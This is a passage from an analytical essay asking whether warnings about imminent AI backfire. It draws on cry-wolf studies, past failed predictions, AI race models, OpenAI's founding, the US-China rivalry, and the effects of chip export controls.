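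This result is weaker than it first appears. The average respondent lived in a county where about 87% of warnings were false alarms, and about 30% of respondents lived where all of them were. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about what happens when false alarms are rare. People may also misreport what they did during a warning. Lim and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 804 people, by Trainor and colleagues, in which the actual false-alarm ratio did predict protective action, though not how common people thought false alarms were. Lim and colleagues also list LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect, but only its finding about slightly fewer false alarms supports that.

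The studies suggest that repeated false alarms are likely to reduce trust but give little reason to expect them to destroy it. These findings are hard to apply to AI because tornado warnings differ from warnings about AI. Forecasters issue warnings for about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes, so residents see successes as well as failures, and taking shelter usually takes only a few minutes. Nobody has yet seen an AI takeover, and pausing AI development would cost a great deal. Both differences suggest that false alarms about AI would do more damage. On the other hand, people can see that AI is improving, whereas after a false tornado alarm they see no sign of danger.

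All of these studies measure loss of trust in the source that gave the warning, so they can't show whether people who hear a false alarm from one AI forecaster stop listening to another. History offers better evidence on that question.

### Earlier predictions that failed

AI researchers have lost credibility over failed predictions before. In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated some 60 Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, suggested that machine translation might be a reality in important fields within three to five years. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the US government had set up to review the work, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The committee saw no prospect of it becoming useful soon. American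 funding for the field collapsed and took more than a decade to recover.

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review AI research. In his 1973 report, he wrote that no part of the field had achieved the major impact its researchers had promised. He thought well of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain, but was most critical of the work meant to connect the two, including general-purpose robots. The government then cut support for AI at all but a few universities. Substantial funding returned only in 1983, with Alvey, a national computing programme.

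These cases support two of the premises. Failed predictions did reduce a field's resources for about ten years, and the cuts hurt people who hadn't made the predictions. Computational linguistics suffered too, even though the ALPAC committee had recommended more support for basic research in it.

These cases are only partly comparable to AI warnings. Dostert and his colleagues promised a benefit in return for public money, and their funders could check whether they delivered it. People who warn about AI are asking others to guard against a harm, and if it doesn't occur in a given year, that is much weaker evidence that they were wrong. In both cases the damage came from an official review, whereas the cry-wolf argument assumes that a predicted date passing is enough to cause it. Failed predictions also weren't the only cause of the cuts, since a 1969 US law restricting the Pentagon to research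 with a clear military purpose reduced AI funding too. Historians remember these two episodes because funding collapsed, while nobody keeps a list of failed predictions that had no consequences.

The American swine flu campaign of 1976 is a closer parallel because it began with a warning. In February of that year, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, director of the Centers for Disease Control, wrote of a "strong possibility" that it would spread widely and recommended vaccinating the whole country. Within days, the warning had reached the budget office as a forecast. The health secretary, David Mathews, wrote, "The projections are that this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976." Experts had said only that this might happen.

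President Gerald Ford announced the campaign in March, and vaccination began in October. More than 40 million people got the vaccine in about ten weeks. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, but the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it. The government suspended the campaign in December, and Sencer lost his job early the next year.

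The urgent action clearly backfired in the strict sense, because the vaccine harmed people whom the virus would never have reached. The case is weaker evidence about false alarms alone, since much of the anger was about the injuries. A warning followed by a harmless precaution might have damaged trust in the government far less. It is also unclear how long the damage lasted. When another swine flu virus caused a pandemic in 2009, about 80 million Americans got vaccinated, a slightly larger share of the population than in 1976. More might have done so without the earlier fiasco, but there is no way to check.

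### The cost of being too cautious

Forecasters can also lose credibility by underestimating AI progress. Todd's October 2026 comparison of forecasts with events is the best evidence that most of them underestimated it. He checked his own predictions and those of superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 | Hundreds of important ones solved by October 2026 |
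| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

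The survey in the first row covered more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and their median forecast was off by almost three decades. Company leaders did best, though they were a little too optimistic. Assuming that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have worked well. Most forecasters, including Todd, were more cautious about the economy and correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

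Even people who follow AI professionally can underestimate how fast it improves. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) discusses her 14 January 2026 prediction that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human 24 hours about half the time. The best model at the time managed tasks of about five hours. By early March, a newer model had reached an estimated 12 hours, though with a very wide margin of error, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative.

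For someone worried about credibility, this changes the calculation. Let *F* be the trust lost by warning about something that doesn't happen, and *M* the trust lost by failing to warn about something that does. If the event has probability *p*, warning costs less trust on average whenever (1 − *p*) × *F* is smaller than *p* × *M*, or equivalently

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm and a missed event damage credibility equally, a forecaster who cares only about credibility should warn when the event is more likely than not. If a miss does four times as much damage, a 20% chance is enough. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and colleagues in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms reduced trust in the National Weather Service. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter warning times affected casualties by about the same amount, so they doubted that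 the service could save lives by accepting more false alarms in exchange for longer warnings, or the reverse.

Todd's evidence can't supply the numbers for AI because he measured accuracy, not trust. Superforecasters were badly wrong about AI progress, but he doesn't show that anyone has stopped consulting them. False alarms may be easier to remember than overly cautious forecasts. When a forecast has a year in its title, readers know when to check it, but few people go back to a cautious forecast to see how far off it was.

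Predicting near-term progress well also doesn't mean being right about when transformative AI will arrive. In Epoch AI's review, half the forecasters expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their forecasts for 2025 were slightly less accurate than those of people who expected this to happen later, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The median forecast was close on several benchmarks but far too low on revenue for three leading companies, which was $30.4 billion rather than the predicted $16 billion.

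Which side loses more credibility also depends mainly on when AI comes. People who told governments not to worry will have made the more serious mistake if it comes early. If it comes late, they will have been wrong about mathematics and revenue but right about the date, which their critics got wrong. Todd's scoring is therefore a good reason to risk a false alarm, but it doesn't reduce the damage a false alarm does if AI comes late.

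## Hype and the race between AI developers

Warnings about AI can also do harm because people believe them. Someone who hears that AI will soon give its first owner decisive power over everyone else may conclude either that the world should slow down or that they should try to become that owner.

Belief in short timelines gives AI developers more reason to race, and the race then reinforces itself. A six-month lead is worth little if advanced AI is twenty years away, because the lead will change hands many times, but it might decide who wins if advanced AI is three years away. Investors who would have waited put money in, and some of them back new companies. Each developer then has more rivals and less room to be careful, and anyone who proposes slowing down seems to be accepting defeat. When California considered a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests of powerful AI models, opponents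 ran a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

Two companies that both expect transformative AI in three years have little reason to race if second place is nearly as good as first. But many people with short timelines expect AI soon because they think it will take over AI research, which could also turn a small lead into a huge one and let the winner take everything.

### A near prize and a distant one

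*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a game in which the distance to the prize changes how developers behave. Two developers work towards the prize in rounds and share the income from a market along the way. Each can take safety precautions, which cost money, or ignore them and work faster. The first to finish wins the prize, and they split it if they tie. The values below come from the paper.

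| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | Rounds of work needed to win | 100 or 1,000,000 |
| *B* | The prize | 10,000 |
| *b* | Market income available in each round | 4 |
| *c* | Cost of safety precautions in each round | 1 |
| *s* | Speed of an unsafe developer (a safe one has speed 1) | 1.5 |
| *r* | Chance that a developer who always ignores safety suffers a disaster and loses everything | 60% |
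| *d* | Chance in each round that outsiders discover unsafe work, which costs the developer that round's income | 10% |

In the 100-round race, the prize is worth 100 per round. Two safe developers each get half of that, plus 2 from the market, minus 1 for precautions, or 51. A developer who cuts corners against a safe rival wins the whole prize and finishes 1.5 times as fast, so the prize is worth 150 per round. The market adds 2.16 on average. But the developer has only a 40% chance of keeping this total, so its average payoff is 0.4 × 152.16, or 60.9 per round. The same method gives the other average payoffs.

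| Race | Developer's choice | Rival is safe | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | Safe | 51 | 0.84 |
| 100 rounds | Cuts corners | 60.9 | 30.8 |
| 1,000,000 rounds | Safe | 1.005 | 0.84 |
| 1,000,000 rounds | Cuts corners | 0.87 | 0.795 |

The short and long races have the same prize and the same risk of disaster. In the short race, each developer does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, so both cut corners and get 30.8, when they could have had 51 by both taking precautions. In the long race, the prize adds almost nothing to each round, and each developer does better by taking precautions, again whatever its rival does.

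These values give a third result between about 7,400 and 62,500 rounds, where each developer does best by matching its rival. Two careful developers would stay careful, but either would start cutting corners if it expected the other to. Talk of an imminent finish may do the most harm in this range, because it can set off a race between developers who would otherwise have stayed careful.

Han and colleagues show that the outcome of a short race depends only on the speed advantage from cutting corners (*s*) and the risk of disaster (*r*). Developers are better off if everyone is safe whenever *r* > 1 − 1/*s*, but safe behaviour spreads without outside help only when *r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). At *s* = 1.5, any disaster risk between 33% and 78% therefore leads to a race that leaves developers worse off than if all were safe. With five developers the upper limit rises to 94%, because a single corner-cutter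 can win, so new rivals make the problem worse even if the prize gets no closer.

Below 33%, the developers gain from speed, and Han and colleagues warn that safety rules would hurt them. In long races, the model can even produce too much caution. But "social welfare" in the model is only the developers' average payoff. In a disaster, the careless developer loses its earnings and, in one version, its rival loses some too, but the model doesn't include harm to the public. Its case for risk-taking therefore doesn't apply to AI that could take over from humanity.

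The model also doesn't show that hype causes racing. *W* is the true number of rounds, and the simulated developers learn by copying whoever has earned more. If the prize really is distant, corner-cutters earn less and others stop copying them, regardless of what anyone predicted. Real developers can't learn this way because they run the race only once, so they must rely on forecasts. Suppose two of them believe the prize is 100 rounds away when it is a million. Both cut corners, and each earns 0.795 per round instead of 1.005 while running an avoidable 60% risk of disaster. Han and colleagues say that rhetoric about how close AGI is might strongly influence a race, but they leave this to future work.

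Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already modelled an AI race with no clock at all. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much teams mind losing: at 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the risk of disaster is

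1 − *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *e* × *n*. With *μ* = 1, two teams at full enmity face a 50% risk and five teams face 80%. Halving the enmity between the two removes the risk entirely. Letting two bitter rivals see each other's capabilities raises it from 50% to 67%, because a team with a close competitor now knows it.

A forecast of when AI will arrive has no direct effect in this model, but the claims and funding that often come with it do. Saying that the free world is lost if China wins raises *e*, and a funding boom raises *n*.

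The two papers disagree about long races. Armstrong and colleagues expect a longer race to give teams time to gradually reduce their precautions, while Han and colleagues find that developers are careful when the finish is far off. In Han's model, developers earn money during the race and can lose it in a disaster, whereas in Armstrong's the only reward is for winning. Today's AI companies have large incomes to protect, but they earn much of that money by having the best models, so even a distant finish may not make them much more careful.

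### Fear of rivals and the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

The best evidence that worry about AI creates new AI developers comes from emails between OpenAI's founders. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. In the same email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". He and Musk announced OpenAI that December.

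OpenAI's co-founders began discussing dates soon afterwards. In February 2016, Musk estimated that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, probably had a more than 10% chance of creating a "deep mind" within two to three years. He wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency". According to The Decoder, he also told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that month that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In July 2017 a third co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that, given the right algorithm, there could be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" in as little as four years. In the same email he asked for about eight times as many processors and said the plan would need a lot of capital.

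Nine days later, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and called it "Maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and proposed a for-profit company from 2018. OpenAI set one up in 2019. By then Musk had left, and in 2023 he started a competitor, xAI. So OpenAI, founded partly to keep AI out of Google's hands, led to a third large developer.

These emails show that fear of a rival helped to start OpenAI, and that its leaders used short timelines to argue for urgency and money. Short timelines may not have prompted its founding, since Altman's first email gives no date and someone who distrusted Google could have made the same proposal while expecting AI in fifty years. The emails are also a partial selection. OpenAI (2024) published the ones about its finances, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, to defend itself against a lawsuit from Musk.

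Some of the forecasts behind this urgency were far too early. Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, by 2020. When that year passed, OpenAI kept its capital and continued operating. This is close to a real case of backfire. People raised money for a race partly because they expected fast progress, and the extra competitor remained when some of that progress came late. It is much harder to say how much sooner AI will arrive because of OpenAI. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and someone else would probably have built large language models from it. Still, ChatGPT set off a rush of investment in late 2022 that might otherwise have come later.

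The AI safety community's own part in this is less certain. Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, who also co-wrote the race model above. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, credits the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit with roots in the AI safety community, with a "key role in inspiring Elon Musk to create OpenAI". It adds that many efforts to reduce AI risk may have sped up AI development. The essay offers no evidence for either claim, and the founders' emails suggest that Google and DeepMind prompted them to start OpenAI.

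Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace of progress alarmed them, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published in November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) explains that the company set out to build AI carefully and make other developers copy its precautions, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He acknowledges that this strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

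Amodei's admission is good evidence that Anthropic has sped up AI, because an AI company's chief executive has little to gain from making it. He doesn't estimate by how much, and he thinks the company's record justifies the strategy overall. His argument depends more on many companies being able to build powerful AI than on it arriving by a particular year. For both companies, there is much better evidence that worry about AI influenced them than that short timelines did.

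### The race with China

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy to beat China. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and that has more than $1.5 billion in assets, according to Transformer. So some people did invest on the basis of the essay's ideas, though the amount is very small compared with what the large technology companies spend.

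In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted a government AGI project five months earlier and may have influenced the commission, but the timing doesn't show that he did. The idea dates back to at least 2017, when Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

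The evidence about the Biden administration is somewhat better. Transformer reports that three ideas became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT came out: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would have a lasting advantage. Some groups that shaped the administration's thinking had funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. Officials concentrated on keeping China behind, largely through chip export controls. Belief in short timelines probably made that goal seem more urgent, but the administration issued the first broad controls a month before ChatGPT came out, and the US had plenty of other reasons to compete with China.

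Talk of an AI race also doesn't depend on short timelines. Mark Zuckerberg was already warning the Senate in 2018 that rules on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan aims at "global dominance", even though Krishnan, one of the administration's AI advisers, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI. David Sacks defines winning as the world running on American technology. Even if every forecaster had predicted AGI in 2060, companies would still have wanted government contracts and lighter regulation, and citing the threat of China would still have been a good way to get them.

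In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, called the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", because people who believe it may make it come true. The Transformer article, which draws on a later paper he co-wrote, makes a good case that China's government wasn't racing to AGI. China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious attempt would require. Public plans can't rule out a secret programme, but it would also need an enormous number of chips.

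The evidence that American rhetoric has changed what China does is weaker. At a Shanghai conference in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan, which opens with a line about a race, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. That difficulty matters, but the complaint is a single remark and doesn't show that anyone in China started to build faster.

### The missile gap

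The United States has raced before to close a gap that did not exist. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The following year, American intelligence analysts thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

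Satellite photographs then showed a gap in America's favour. In September 1961, analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably about four. The build-up continued anyway. Kennedy had already sped up programmes that Dwight Eisenhower had begun, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of that period, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. By the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

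The missile gap was a false alarm that helped to create the threat it described. Correcting the estimate didn't stop the race, because by then the programmes and budgets were in place and the Soviet Union was worried. OpenAI likewise outlasted the forecasts that had helped to justify its funding. But the missile gap was not the only cause of the race. Sputnik was a real achievement, the US armed services wanted missiles anyway, and the Soviet leadership had its own reasons to catch up, including its retreat from Cuba in 1962.

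The comparison with the missile gap probably understates the problem for AI. In the 1950s the US overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and satellite photographs could correct that within a few years, but no photograph can show how far away transformative AI is. Extra missiles also added to an existing danger, whereas extra investment in AI can bring forward a technology that doesn't exist yet.

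### Short timelines as a reason to slow down

Believing that AI is close can also make people want to slow down, which they would have little reason to do if they thought it was twenty years away. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dissented two days before. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub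 Pachocki, has since proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI better (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

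The delay may be substantial for Anthropic, but it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days for that change, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Other measures would do more. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving its successors. Lifland expects that continuing this practice while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The gain is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is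 only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting the computing power companies spend on making AI more capable to 15% of their total would cause a delay of about a year. These figures come mostly from the AI Futures Project and its model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Slowing down is therefore harder than speeding up. A few people could found OpenAI without anyone's permission, and every other developer had to respond. A company that slows down alone mostly falls behind, like the safe developer in Han and colleagues' model of a short race, which gets 0.84 when its rival cuts corners and 51 when it doesn't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc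 decisions. The 2026 calls for a slowdown have so far produced delays of days or weeks, but if they lead to a binding agreement, they could delay AI by more than the hype of earlier years advanced it.

The usefulness of restraint also depends on its timing. Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. If he is right, a warning given many years too early can't produce much useful delay, although it can lead people to start a research field or, as in 2015, a company. The restraint that short timelines inspire is therefore most valuable when they are correct, and it does less to limit the harm they cause when AI is still far away.

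### When a late arrival becomes an early one

A faster race between developers can make AI arrive sooner, unlike most of the harms that urgent action can do if timelines are long. Suppose transformative AI would have arrived in 2040, but warnings that it was due by 2030 attract enough money and competitors to bring it forward to 2033. People who were counting on the extra seven years lose them, including those who never bet on short timelines. A research programme that needed until 2038 will now finish too late, and more money can't make up the lost time. The developers who build the AI will also have spent years cutting corners to stay ahead.

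This kind of mistake is hard to notice. When a forecast date passes uneventfully, the forecaster at least learns something, even if the whole field loses some trust. In this example, the forecaster who said 2030 was ten years out but appears to have missed by only three, because nobody can observe the 2040 arrival that would have happened without the speed-up. People who helped speed AI up would see their record improve, and might take that as encouragement to issue more warnings of the same kind.

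The possible loss is greater if AI would otherwise have arrived later. If AI will arrive within two years anyway, a warning can't bring it forward by more than two years, and one more speech would probably bring it forward by much less. The effect of each new warning has also shrunk as the industry has grown. In 2015 an exchange of emails could lead to a new AI lab. American companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and their investors can look at revenue instead of forecasts. Most of the acceleration that warnings could cause through private investment has probably already happened. Warnings could still speed up AI considerably through governments, for example by persuading Congress to fund a Manhattan Project for AI.

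## Policies that help if AI comes soon and hurt if it comes late

A government that expects transformative AI soon may try to hold back a rival, which can make the rival stronger later. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. If transformative AI arrives soon, China will have less computing power when it matters most. If it arrives late, China will have had many years to build its own chip industry, and the controls will have given it a strong reason to do so.

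Ord writes in his Forethought essay that White House officials considered this risk while drafting the controls, but were focused on shorter timelines. He warns that by 2035 the controls "may well have backfired", because China will have had 13 years to get good at making chips.

### Chips and chipmaking equipment

A ban on selling AI chips to China starts to hold back Chinese AI fairly quickly, within about two years. Erich Grunewald, who has researched Chinese chipmaking, estimates that a company needs six to 12 months to buy and install the chips and another six to 18 months to train a model on them.

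A ban on chipmaking equipment takes much longer to have an effect. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked the sale of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. EUV machines print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Grunewald thinks the harm to SMIC was apparent by 2023. He expects equipment controls introduced in 2025 to reduce chip production in the late 2020s and to affect AI models from about 2030.

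The benefits of new equipment controls come in the 2030s, so the controls are almost useless to someone who expects transformative AI in 2027 or 2028. Only the ban on chips is therefore a bet on short timelines.

The chip ban also sends customers to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia run their models on Huawei's Ascend chips, which exposes faults in Huawei's software that it can then fix. Epoch AI describes how this could become a self-reinforcing cycle, in which better chips lead to better Chinese models and then to more useful feedback. The equipment ban works against that cycle by limiting how many chips Huawei can get made.

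AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025) found that the equipment controls had worked better than the chip controls. The equipment controls had severely slowed Chinese chipmaking. Chinese labs still produced models close to the best American ones despite the chip controls, though the shortage of chips seemed to make it harder to offer those models to many users.

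### What the controls are worth in different futures

Jake Sullivan was Joe Biden's national security adviser when the United States introduced the 2022 controls. In January 2026, he and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in Foreign Affairs. They argue that every confident AI policy depends on hidden assumptions about whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether others can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI.

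The three questions have two possible answers each, which gives eight possible worlds. This is roughly how valuable Sullivan and Feldman think export controls are in the four worlds where China is racing.

| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches superintelligence | Tighten them as far as the US can enforce them | Useless if China has its own chips; otherwise they buy some time |
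| AI levels off | Still valuable, if they don't hinder the spread of American AI abroad | Little benefit, and in extreme cases harmful |

On this view, how easily China can catch up matters at least as much as how far AI progresses. But Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that the controls also affect how easily China can catch up. A ban that leads China to develop a complete supply of its own chips would eventually move the world from the left column to the right one, where the ban is worth much less.

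The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a reply in February, *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen...* (2026). It defended Donald Trump's decision two months earlier to allow sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip though well short of the company's best. Brookings argued that the strictest export controls might have made sense if delaying China by a few years would let American companies reach superintelligence first. But it said that AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall", and that without that justification the controls would mainly shut American suppliers out of the world's biggest chip market and let Chinese chips replace theirs.

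Events have overtaken the claim about a wall, as AI's mathematical results and METR's November findings about Anthropic show.

The argument was conditional, though, so it could still appeal to someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away. That belief weakens the case for strict controls but doesn't necessarily justify loose ones. Sullivan and Feldman's table includes a world without superintelligence in which controls remain valuable because China still finds it hard to catch up. The commercial half of the argument also assumes that China would keep buying American chips if it could. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Beijing has been blocking imports from Nvidia and pressing companies to buy Chinese. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was halting all sales to China.

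Loosening chip export controls would also do immediate harm if AI comes soon. The Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

Ord worries that the controls lose their effect over time. Barath Harithas argued the opposite in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He thought that in the near term China could combine smuggled chips, weakened export models and its own production to give at least one lab enough computing power to match American training runs. By 2030, a single leading model might need millions of chips, and these sources would no longer be enough. If he is right, the controls are least effective when AI comes early.

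The disagreement is partly about whether China's chip production will grow faster than the computing power that leading AI requires. Better algorithms could reduce that requirement. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that built highly competitive models at much lower cost than its American rivals. But more efficient algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, since the same chips can then run more copies of a model.

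Grunewald thinks the export controls could limit Chinese computing power well into the 2030s and perhaps the 2040s. Without EUV machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC prints each layer of a chip in several passes with older equipment. This is slower and ruins more chips, and he expects the method to reach a hard limit within a few chip generations. SMEE, a Chinese company founded to build chip-printing machines, still had almost no market share 23 years later, when he was writing. The usual reply, that Beijing will spend whatever it takes if the embargo lasts long enough, is plausible over 15 years, but SMEE's history suggests that money doesn't guarantee success.

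### Chinese chips in late 2026

China shows little sign so far of catching up in chip production. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year.

| | Huawei, 2026 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

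Even Huawei's figure depends heavily on foreign parts. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and China is only beginning to make it in quantity. About 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, half will use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest will use up a stockpile of foreign memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

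*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs to count and measure the cooling units on its roofs, then estimated how much power the buildings could use and how many chips they held. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of only 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

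Nearly all the chips at Horinger are Ascend 910Cs. When analysts took one apart, they found processors made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and memory from South Korea. Huawei had illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through a shell company. Horinger is therefore better evidence of smuggling than of a domestic industry that the controls have created.

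It also counts against Harithas's view that China could match the largest American sites in the near term, unless China is hiding something much bigger. However, the controls can't account for the whole gap. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong post, notes that American companies were investing four to five times as much as Chinese ones.

DeepSeek's recent work is the best evidence for the backfire argument. On 1 December it released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). TMTPost's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* reports that Ascend chips already handle large-scale user traffic, and that the model typically starts to answer within 277 milliseconds even when prompts average 98,000 tokens (fragments of text).

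*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the feedback loop that critics of the chip ban feared, in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can't get elsewhere, and DeepSeek supplies the demanding work that Huawei needs to improve them. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028.

Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but had to return to Nvidia's, despite help from Huawei's engineers. Others may have done better since. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's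 and that Chinese labs use Nvidia chips when they can get them.

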